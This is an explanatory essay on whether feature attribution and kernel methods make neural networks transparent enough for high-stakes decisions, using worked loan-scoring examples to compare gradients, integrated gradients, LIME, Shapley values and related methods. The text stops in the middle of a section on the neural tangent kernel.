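# Whether Attribution and Kernel Methods Make Neural Networks Transparent Enough for High-Stakes Decisions

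## Why are neural networks opaque, and when is transparency usable?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Given many past cases with known answers (scans with diagnoses, loan applications with repayment records), a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs come close to those answers. People then use the network on new cases to read medical images, score borrowers and screen job applicants, often with high accuracy. However, the network does not give reasons for its outputs. When it scores a loan application, for example, usually neither the applicant, the lender, nor the engineer who built the network can explain the score.

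Researchers have built two families of tools to fill that gap. Feature attribution methods score how much each feature (a single input to the model, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word) contributed to one prediction. Kernel methods use a function, called a kernel, that measures how similar two inputs are. Researchers use it to rewrite a network as a weighted comparison between a new case and the training data, or to work out which input patterns the network has learned to respond to. Whether either family makes a network transparent enough for high-stakes decisions depends on what happens inside the network and what people need to know about it.

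### A network small enough to read

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron, as Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe it, takes the values from the layer before, adds them up with weights, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Suppose a lender uses a tiny network with two inputs, income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Between inputs and output sit two neurons:

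$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 2x_2 - x_1 - 1)$$

$$\text{score} = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

The nonlinear function is the "max", which replaces any negative sum with zero. The lender approves applications that score 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars and debts of 30,000 dollars has $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$, so both neurons output 1. Her score is 1, and the lender turns her down.

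The gradient of the score is a list of numbers, one for each input, giving the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the other is held fixed. For this applicant the gradient is +5 for income and −7 for debt. (Income enters the first neuron with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, which gives 3 × 1 − 2 × (−1) = 5; the debt figure is calculated the same way.) An extra 2,000 dollars of income, or 0.2 units, would therefore raise her score by 1 and get her the loan. For a man with the same income and debts of only 20,000, the second neuron's sum is negative, so that neuron outputs zero and his gradient is +3 for income and −3 for debt, even though the network's weights are the same.

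Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. The computer calculates how the prediction error would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Many explanations use gradients with respect to the inputs, which are limited in what they can explain. Montavon and colleagues point out that, for a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car in the first place.

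The lender's network has only seven numbers, so a person can work through it by hand. Its first neuron has a natural name, income left over after debt, though the second is harder to name. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives two reasons why full access to them does not help much. There are too many operations for a person to survey, and the individual operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning that no single one corresponds to anything a person has a concept for. An engineer can state the arithmetic without knowing why it led to one output rather than another, and she cannot easily foresee mistakes. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

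### Secrecy is a different problem

People also call a system opaque when its owner will not show it to them. Even a five-line scorecard is opaque to a borrower who is not allowed to see it. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* separates three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for a lack of technical knowledge, but neither makes a model with a billion weights understandable.

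The best-known court case in this area, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerns secrecy at least as much as complexity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentencing court's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, although Loomis could not verify his score (Stewart, 2026, *Beyond Explanation*). Attribution and kernel methods address complexity, but they help an outsider only if the tool's owner runs them or lets somebody else do so.

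### Whole model, parts, training

The standard vocabulary for transparency comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example by proving that it always reaches the same solution. Researchers still sort models this way, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

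Simple models are not automatically transparent. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of features. Lipton notes that the weights can mislead even when there are few features. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. He concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense.

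Kernel machines are an instructive case. Such a model has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, K(x, x_i)$$

where the $x_i$ are the training examples, $K$ is the kernel that scores their similarity to the new input $x$, and each $\alpha_i$ is a weight. Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, observe that the model is transparent as a sum, and that its training problem has a unique solution which others can reproduce. The choice of kernel may not be transparent at all. The common Gaussian kernel, for example, treats inputs as similar when the straight-line distance between them is small. Applied to the lender's two features, it would count a gap of 10,000 dollars in income as exactly equal to the same gap in debt, and somebody ought to be able to say why. With neural networks, Roscher and colleagues find the structure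 easy to write down, but designers pick layer sizes and training settings largely by rule of thumb, and training runs can end in different solutions. Rewriting a network as a kernel machine may therefore produce a readable sum with an unreadable kernel inside it.

### Explanations after the fact

An attribution for a finished network is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the model is trained. Some researchers prefer to build models that people can understand from the start. Lipton remarks that people also explain themselves post hoc, since we may decide by one process and explain the decision by another. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they don't require giving up accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that they add a second layer of uncertainty, because the explanation only approximates the model and the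 user cannot tell how well. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies with a claim that experiments can test: approximations can still improve clinicians' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of clinician and machine together.

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation, such as the rejected applicant's gradient, concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns how the model behaves across all inputs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes the global aim as understanding how a trained model makes predictions and which of its parts matter most. Reading a local explanation as a global one is a mistake. Debt lowers the first applicant's score by 7 points per unit, but the lender could not conclude from this that the same rate applies to the second applicant. Lipton warns that for image networks, moving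 a single pixel may produce a very different map of important regions.

The most important distinction is between faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons the model never used, which they think may be the worst case. They also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model.

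Recent experiments support distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), training image classifiers to produce more sensible-looking explanations improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. One variant could make classifiers rely less on a misleading shortcut in the data while making their explanations less faithful. A faithful explanation of a badly trained model is useful because it describes the model accurately, but it gives no reason to trust the model.

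Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and every test is a proxy. For example, a network might class a film review as negative because it contains "dreadful" and "tedious", either of which would have been enough. An explanation that highlights only "dreadful" does well on a test of sufficiency, which keeps the highlighted word and checks whether the output stays the same, but badly on a test of comprehensiveness, which deletes the word and checks whether the output changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures, and a third that checks predicted changes in the output, can rank the same pair of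 explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere and propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input.

### Usable transparency

If faithfulness comes in degrees and depends on use, we can't judge whether a network is transparent without specifying the user and the task. Usable transparency therefore means a faithful explanation that helps that user do that task measurably better than they would without it.

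The definition needs both faithfulness and usefulness. A printout of every weight is perfectly faithful, but it would not help a loan officer make better decisions. Less obviously, an explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and perform better, even though every explanation is false.

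*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes developers, users and people concerned with fairness and accountability, each with different reasons for wanting an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists objectives for explanations, including debugging a model, detecting its mistakes and contesting its decisions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that context shapes what counts as a good explanation. Four tasks cover most of what matters in a high-stakes decision.

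Transparency can help a professional check a case. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Transparency succeeds here if she accepts the model's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones more often than she would have unaided, whether or not she feels better informed.

An explanation may fall well short of what a person needs to contest a decision. Stewart describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She now understands the refusal in a sense, but she cannot verify that the lender had her data right, test whether a change would alter the outcome, or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart collected 120 resolved legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, in which challengers with at least partial access to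 evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly drives much of this difference, and 11 cases is a small sample. Still, Stewart sensibly proposes letting people submit altered inputs to see whether the decision changes, which requires no view of the model's internals.

An auditor looks for bias and for spurious features, which predict the answer in the data but should not drive the decision. Lipton retells the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. In the data, these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. The auditor needs a method that reveals such a pattern when she does not already suspect it.

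Finally, the developer has to repair the model, so an explanation is useful to her if it leads to a fix that also works on new data. Buijsman cautions that although the moon error was easy to diagnose from the output alone, subtler errors are not, and that even a correct diagnosis often leaves developers with few options besides retraining on different data.

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake seriously harms someone's health, liberty, livelihood or home, and that person has little power to avoid it or go elsewhere. Stewart's examples include refusals of employment, credit and housing. Medical diagnosis and criminal sentencing also qualify. Recommending a film does not, even if the network that does it is opaque.

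### Is proven accuracy enough?

Some philosophers deny that high-stakes decisions need explanations. The best-known argument is Alex John London's, which Hatherley and colleagues summarise and then criticise. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody fully understands lithium today. Patients want treatment that works, so he calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate model merely because it is simpler. Durán and Jongsma, as Buijsman reports, hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its results. By their standard, a system that predicted criminality from faces would be unreliable even with good test scores, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate crime. Krishnan extends the argument to discrimination, which auditors can detect by comparing outcomes across groups, without examining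 how the model works internally.

This position may well be right for something like dosing a drug, where trials can establish that patients do better, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that an accurate model doesn't necessarily lead people to make accurate decisions. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those advised by a system that was right 86 percent of the time scored 53.9 percent, against 55.5 percent for a control group without it, mostly because they kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. Hatherley and colleagues similarly point out that technical accuracy in medicine does not guarantee healthier patients.

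The other weakness concerns individual decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, of whom 9,000 would repay, and a model classifies 95 percent of them correctly. If 300 of its 500 errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, the lender refuses 1,100 people, and 27 percent of those refusals are wrong. A refused applicant cannot learn from the accuracy figure whether she is one of the 300. Buijsman argues that general information about a system's aims, performance and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but that they cannot challenge the reasoning behind an individual decision without knowing what it was.

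He concedes that if an opaque system produces better final outcomes, despite the trouble people have working with it, then no argument from outcomes counts against it. He also thinks that current methods cannot supply proper explanations, so strictly requiring them would keep networks out of high-stakes decisions altogether. He proposes giving opaque systems supporting roles, in which the human decision-maker can explain the final decision without referring to the network's output.

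## How do feature attribution methods score a network's inputs?

Buijsman's doubts about current explanations are hard to assess without knowing what the numbers in them mean. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate attribution scores, and the results often differ even when nobody has made a mistake. A single neuron with two inputs is enough to show why:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

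Suppose a bank uses it as a risk score, where $x_1$ counts a customer's missed payments and $x_2$ her overdrafts. The bank overlooks the first problem and counts the rest, so a customer with one missed payment and two overdrafts, (1, 2), scores 2. The obvious baseline, or reference input to measure her features against, is a customer with a clean record, (0, 0), who scores 0. How much of the 2 comes from the missed payment, and how much from the overdrafts?

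### Gradients

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a classification by its gradient, the rate at which the output $f$ changes with each feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

At (1, 2) each further problem of either kind adds one point, so the attribution is (1, 1).

They tested the idea on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, given counts of 142 molecular fragments. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, calculated gradients for 4,512 others, and ranked the fragments by average gradient. Nine of the ten fragments known to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. Epoxides make most compounds mutagenic, but chemists had already established that they do not have this effect in steroids.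 The individual gradients matched this exception, which the averages could not show, because the epoxide gradient was just below zero in nearly all the steroids that contained epoxides.

The gradient is limited because it only describes small changes around the input. Baehrens and colleagues note that it is zero at the centre of a cluster, where the model is most certain. Second derivatives can then show which feature matters, though not in which direction, but they are also zero if the function is flat in the whole neighbourhood. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only feature that could have changed the output.

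A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the bank's customer this gives (1, 2). These scores add up to 3, one more than the output, because the gradient at (1, 2) does not reflect the problem that the bank overlooked. If the function were $x_1 + x_2$, the scores would split the output exactly between the two inputs.

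### Taking a feature away

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records how far the output falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline. The customer would score 1 without the missed payment and 0 without the overdrafts, so occlusion also gives (1, 2). With images, researchers usually slide a patch across the picture and record how much the score falls at each position.

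The scores again add up to 3, this time because occlusion counts one point twice. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the theory, separates what each feature contributes by itself from what features contribute only in combination. The missed payment alone would add nothing to a clean record, and the two overdrafts alone would add 1. The remaining point exists only because the customer has both, and occlusion credits it in full to each feature.

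Occlusion can also score an input too low. If a film review contains both "dreadful" and "tedious", and either word alone would be enough for a negative verdict, deleting just one of them changes nothing. Occlusion therefore scores both words at zero, although the verdict depends on them.

### Completeness and linearity

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

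$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues observe that this matters most when people use the output as a number, as when a model estimates insurance premiums. Occlusion and gradient times input both fail the test for the bank's customer. The plain gradient passes only by coincidence. Its scores add up to the customer's output, 1 + 1 = 2, but at (1, 3) the output is 3 and the gradient is still (1, 1).

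The other standard requirement is linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$a_i(\beta f + \gamma g) = \beta \, a_i(f) + \gamma \, a_i(g)$$

A bank that averages the outputs of two networks could then average their explanations as well. All the methods so far satisfy linearity.

Completeness alone doesn't determine the scores, because it gives only one equation and each feature has an unknown score, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. For the bank's customer, the scores (2, 0), (0, 2) and even (10, −8) all satisfy completeness. Researchers narrow the choice by adding requirements, or axioms, such as a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the function's output. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy these axioms and still produce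 useless explanations.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to be complete and to avoid the problem of flat regions. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has moved:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

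When the bank's customer is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, she has $\alpha$ missed payments and $2\alpha$ overdrafts, and the sum inside the neuron is $3\alpha - 1$. The gradient is (0, 0) for the first third of the line, where that sum is negative, and (1, 1) after that, so the average is 2/3 for each feature. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 2 gives scores of 0.67 and 1.33, which add up to 2. The result is always complete, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change between its ends. In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

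Any other path from the baseline to the input would also give complete scores. If the path changes the missed payment first and the overdrafts second, the scores are (0, 2), and in the reverse order they are (1, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. That is a good mathematical reason to choose it, but the line passes through customers with a third of a missed payment. The training data contains no such customers, so the network's behavior there was not checked during training.

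### Working backwards through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output, which it calls relevance, and shares it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of attribution methods, give the basic rule as

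$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}} \, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The missed payment supplies one third of the bank neuron's weighted inputs and the overdrafts two thirds, so they receive (0.67, 1.33), the same as under integrated gradients. The constant −1 gets no share. If it did, the features would get 1 and 2 and the constant −1, which reproduces gradient times input.

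The scores can also depend on how an engineer builds the function. Suppose she subtracts the 1 from the missed payments in an earlier layer and adds the overdrafts afterwards. Every customer's risk score stays the same, but the missed payment now reaches the later layer as 1 − 1 = 0, and relevance propagation gives (0, 2). Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. They show that relevance propagation can violate this requirement, as can DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. Sarpong and Commey treat the property as holding for standard rules in certain architectures, but the basic rule violates it in the bank example, so the stricter view seems right.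 This matters to an auditor because two banks that treat every customer identically could get different explanations.

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors over an image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer, numbered $k$, produces a grid $A^k$ that records where it responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $f_c$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid, uses the averages to weight the grids, adds them up and discards negative values:

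$$L_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

If two detectors have weights 0.5 and −0.2 and respond with 4 and 5 at some position, the map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Where they respond with 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, which the map shows as 0. *Grad-CAM* (2016) calls this a coarse map of the regions that matter for a class. A radiologist viewing such a map over a scan should know that its values do not add up to the output, that its resolution is that of the last layer's grid, and that a blank area may have counted against the diagnosis.

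### LIME

All the gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only its outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each with some features switched off, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a simple model $g$ to the results, usually a linear one, and takes the coefficients as the attribution. With $z_i = 1$ when feature $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

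$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $x_z$ is the altered copy, $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. Switching off a word means deleting it. For a patch of an image, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it, LIME fills the patch with the average of neighbouring pixels.

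The bank's customer has only four copies. The output is 0 with both features off, 0 with only the missed payment on, 1 with only the overdrafts on, and 2 with both on. Suppose the full copy has weight 1, each removal halves the weight, and there is no penalty. The best linear fit with an intercept then gives the missed payment a coefficient of 0.67 and the overdrafts 1.67, and it predicts 1.89 for the customer instead of the real score of 2. As the weight of the empty copy shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 1 and 2, which are the occlusion scores. The explanation therefore depends on how the analyst weights copies by their closeness to the original. Deng and colleagues add that random sampling makes LIME unstable from one run to the next.

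### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a network, his method starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

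Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already switched on, and $v(S)$ is the output with only those features on. The missed payment adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.5. The overdrafts add 1 if they come first and 2 if they come second, which averages to 1.5. Shapley values split equally the one point that is added only when both features are on. They would give "dreadful" and "tedious" half the credit each in the film review.

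Shapley proved that his division is the only one that is complete and linear, gives nothing to a feature that never makes a difference, and treats interchangeable features equally. Integrated gradients have matching properties but give different scores, because Shapley's proof concerns only the outputs with each feature fully on or fully off (four numbers in the bank's case), while integrated gradients also use the network's behavior in between.

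Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

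Exact Shapley values are expensive, because the number of combinations doubles with every feature. Twenty features already require more than a million. Lundberg and Lee found a shortcut called KernelSHAP. They proved that LIME's regression returns the exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and weights the copies by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features switched on. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full copy, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly at both, and that makes the scores complete. For the bank's customer the two remaining copies get a weight of ½ each, and the regression gives (0.5, 1.5). With many features the software runs only a sample of the copies, so the scores it reports are estimates.

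The "kernel" in LIME and KernelSHAP is the weighting $\pi(z)$, which decides how much each altered copy of one input counts in a regression. The kernel in a kernel machine compares the input with training examples, so KernelSHAP does not turn the network into a kernel machine, despite its name. KernelSHAP's weighting does not measure similarity to the input either, because with four features, a copy that keeps one of them counts as much as a copy that keeps three. Baehrens and colleagues did explain kernel machines, including the one that predicted mutations, but they used gradients.

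### One customer, several answers

The table shows the results for the customer at (1, 2). The last column uses a different baseline, a customer with one missed payment and one overdraft, who scores 1.

| Method | What the score measures | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change at the input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | That rate times the distance from the baseline | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
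| Occlusion | Fall in output when one feature returns to the baseline | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | Change collected along a straight line | (0.67, 1.33) | (0, 1) |
| Relevance propagation | Share of each neuron's weighted inputs | (0.67, 1.33) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| LIME, with the weights above | Slope of a linear imitation | (0.67, 1.67) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values | Average change over all orders | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

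These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. A customer who wants to know how much one more overdraft would count against her needs the gradient, while one who wants to know how much her overdrafts have counted against her so far needs a different measure. Sarpong and Commey conclude that we can learn about the network from a disagreement between two methods only if both use the same baseline, path and way of removing features. Otherwise, the disagreement only reflects the analyst's choices.

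### Compared with whom?

The last column shows how much the Shapley values depend on the baseline. When the baseline is a customer who also missed one payment, the missed payment accounts for none of the difference in the model's output, so its Shapley value falls from 0.5 to 0.

The choice of baseline can decide what a rejected applicant is told. The applicant from the lender's network in the previous section, with an income of 40,000 dollars and debts of 30,000, scored 1 and needed 2. If the baseline is a successful applicant with the same income but debts of 20,000, who scores 6, Shapley values and integrated gradients attribute the whole shortfall of 5 points to her debts. If the baseline is a successful applicant with the same debts but an income of 50,000, who also scores 6, they attribute the whole shortfall to her income. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, so a lender could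 choose whichever suited it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, such as a black image. Their formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if the network relies on its being dark. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero to an average baseline reversed the sign of most features' scores. Analysts can also average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. This makes it harder to pick a convenient baseline, but the average depends on whose data they use.

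### Removing features that go together

Features are often correlated, which complicates the use of many baselines. Suppose half the bank's customers have clean records and the other half each have one missed payment and two overdrafts. The average score is 1, which leaves 1 point to explain for a customer at (1, 2).

One approach removes a feature independently of the others. It keeps the customer's missed payment and draws the overdrafts at random from all customers, which gives an average output of 1. Keeping only the overdrafts gives 1.5. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for the missed payment and 0.75 for the overdrafts. The conditional approach draws the missing feature only from customers who match the known one. In this bank, customers have a missed payment exactly when they have two overdrafts, so either fact alone raises the expected output to 2, and each feature gets a Shapley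 value of 0.5.

Independent removal runs the network on customers who do not exist, such as one with two overdrafts and no missed payment, and nothing in training determined how the network should score them. Conditional removal avoids this problem, but it can credit a feature that the network never uses. If the bank's score were just the number of overdrafts, the conditional values would still be (0.5, 0.5), because the number of overdrafts can be inferred from whether the customer missed a payment. Independent removal is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know what the network computes, provided she remembers that some of the test cases are artificial. Conditional values suit someone who wants to know what can be inferred from a feature about the likely output.

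Researchers disagree about whether to use independent or conditional removal. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent removal for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional removal for risk management. Sarpong and Commey suggest using independent removal by default for tabular data and discussing the conditional version when the correlation between features is meaningful. Lundberg and Lee define their values conditionally but approximate them by assuming that features are independent, so the usual software calculates the independent version.

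### How things stand

In one of the two recent surveys, Deng and colleagues think that theory can identify better methods. They report that six of fourteen methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, assign all of every individual and joint effect to the features involved and none to other features. Occlusion, gradient times input and Grad-CAM do not. They favour Shapley values but concede that passing such tests cannot prove an attribution faithful. In the other survey, Sarpong and Commey decline to rank methods and argue that every method relies on assumptions. The bank example supports their argument, since even the Shapley value can be 0.5, 0.25 or 0 for the same missed payment.

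Their remedy is a checklist of ten things that anyone publishing an attribution should report:

1. the model and the exact output that the scores explain
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. the baseline or set of baselines
4. how the method removes features
5. the path or the sampling scheme
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, and the random variation
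8. whether the scores change when somebody randomises the model or its training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could apply

The list is a nonbinding proposal. The third item would help the rejected applicant most, because she could see whom the lender had compared her with.

### When the features are words

Applying these methods to language models requires further choices. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so gradient methods score the numbers in each embedding and add up the scores within each token. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, but the points between that baseline and a token's embedding don't correspond to any word. LIME and Shapley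 value methods instead delete or mask tokens, which produces broken sentences.

Words also depend on each other more than missed payments and overdrafts do. Suppose a model scores "good" as 1, "not" as 0 and "not good" as −1. The Shapley values are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". These values are complete, but a reader could easily conclude that "good" was irrelevant, even though "not" has no effect without it.

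It is also less clear what the scores should explain for a language model. A credit model outputs one number, whereas a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each dependent on those before it. If it writes "we cannot approve your loan", an analyst could explain the probability of "cannot", of the whole sentence, or of a refusal in any wording. An explanation of the word "approve" may assign most of the score to the model's own preceding words rather than to the application. Sarpong and Commey add that the prompt may contain worked examples or retrieved documents, so a whole passage might be the natural feature to score. They also note that calculating dozens of gradients for each explanation requires a prohibitive amount of computation in a model with a trillion parameters. They call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, although their literature search ended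 in April 2025, so it misses later work.

Attention weights can also be used to score inputs. These are the weights with which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one, and the model already calculates them, so no separate calculation is needed. Deng and colleagues regard methods based on attention or Shapley values as often more appropriate for language models than methods like Grad-CAM. But attention weights show where the model drew information from, not how that information affected the output. Sarpong and Commey write that very different attention weights can lead to nearly identical predictions.

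## Can a trained network be rewritten as a kernel machine?

A kernel machine can show a refused borrower which earlier borrowers counted against her, which feature attribution cannot do. This kind of explanation is appealing because doctors and lawyers often argue from earlier cases.

### One term for each past case

A similarity score $K(x, x')$ counts as a kernel if it meets two conditions. It must be symmetric, so that swapping the inputs leaves the score unchanged. It must also be positive semi-definite, which means that the sum $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j)$ is never negative, whatever inputs and numbers $c_i$ one picks. Together the conditions guarantee that some rule $\phi$ turns each input into a list of numbers, its feature vector, such that the kernel is the inner product of two such lists:

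$$K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$$

With a constant $b$ added, the kernel machine from the first section is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) uses a strict definition of a kernel machine, in which neither the constant $b$ nor the weights $a_i$ may depend on the new input $x$.

Suppose a lender's kernel machine has only three past borrowers and $b = 0$. The first borrower repaid and has a weight of 2 and a similarity of 0.9 to the new applicant, which adds 1.8 to her score. The second defaulted and has a weight of −1.5 and a similarity of 0.8, which subtracts 1.2. The third adds 0.1, so her score is 0.7. She can ask whether the lender recorded the default correctly, or whether that borrower really resembles her. Because the weights are fixed, she also knows that the lender gave the default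 the same weight for her as for every other applicant.

### The neural tangent kernel

When a training step corrects a network's output for one customer, it also shifts the outputs for other customers, because they all share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly two customers are linked in this way. Its feature vector is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights:

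$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

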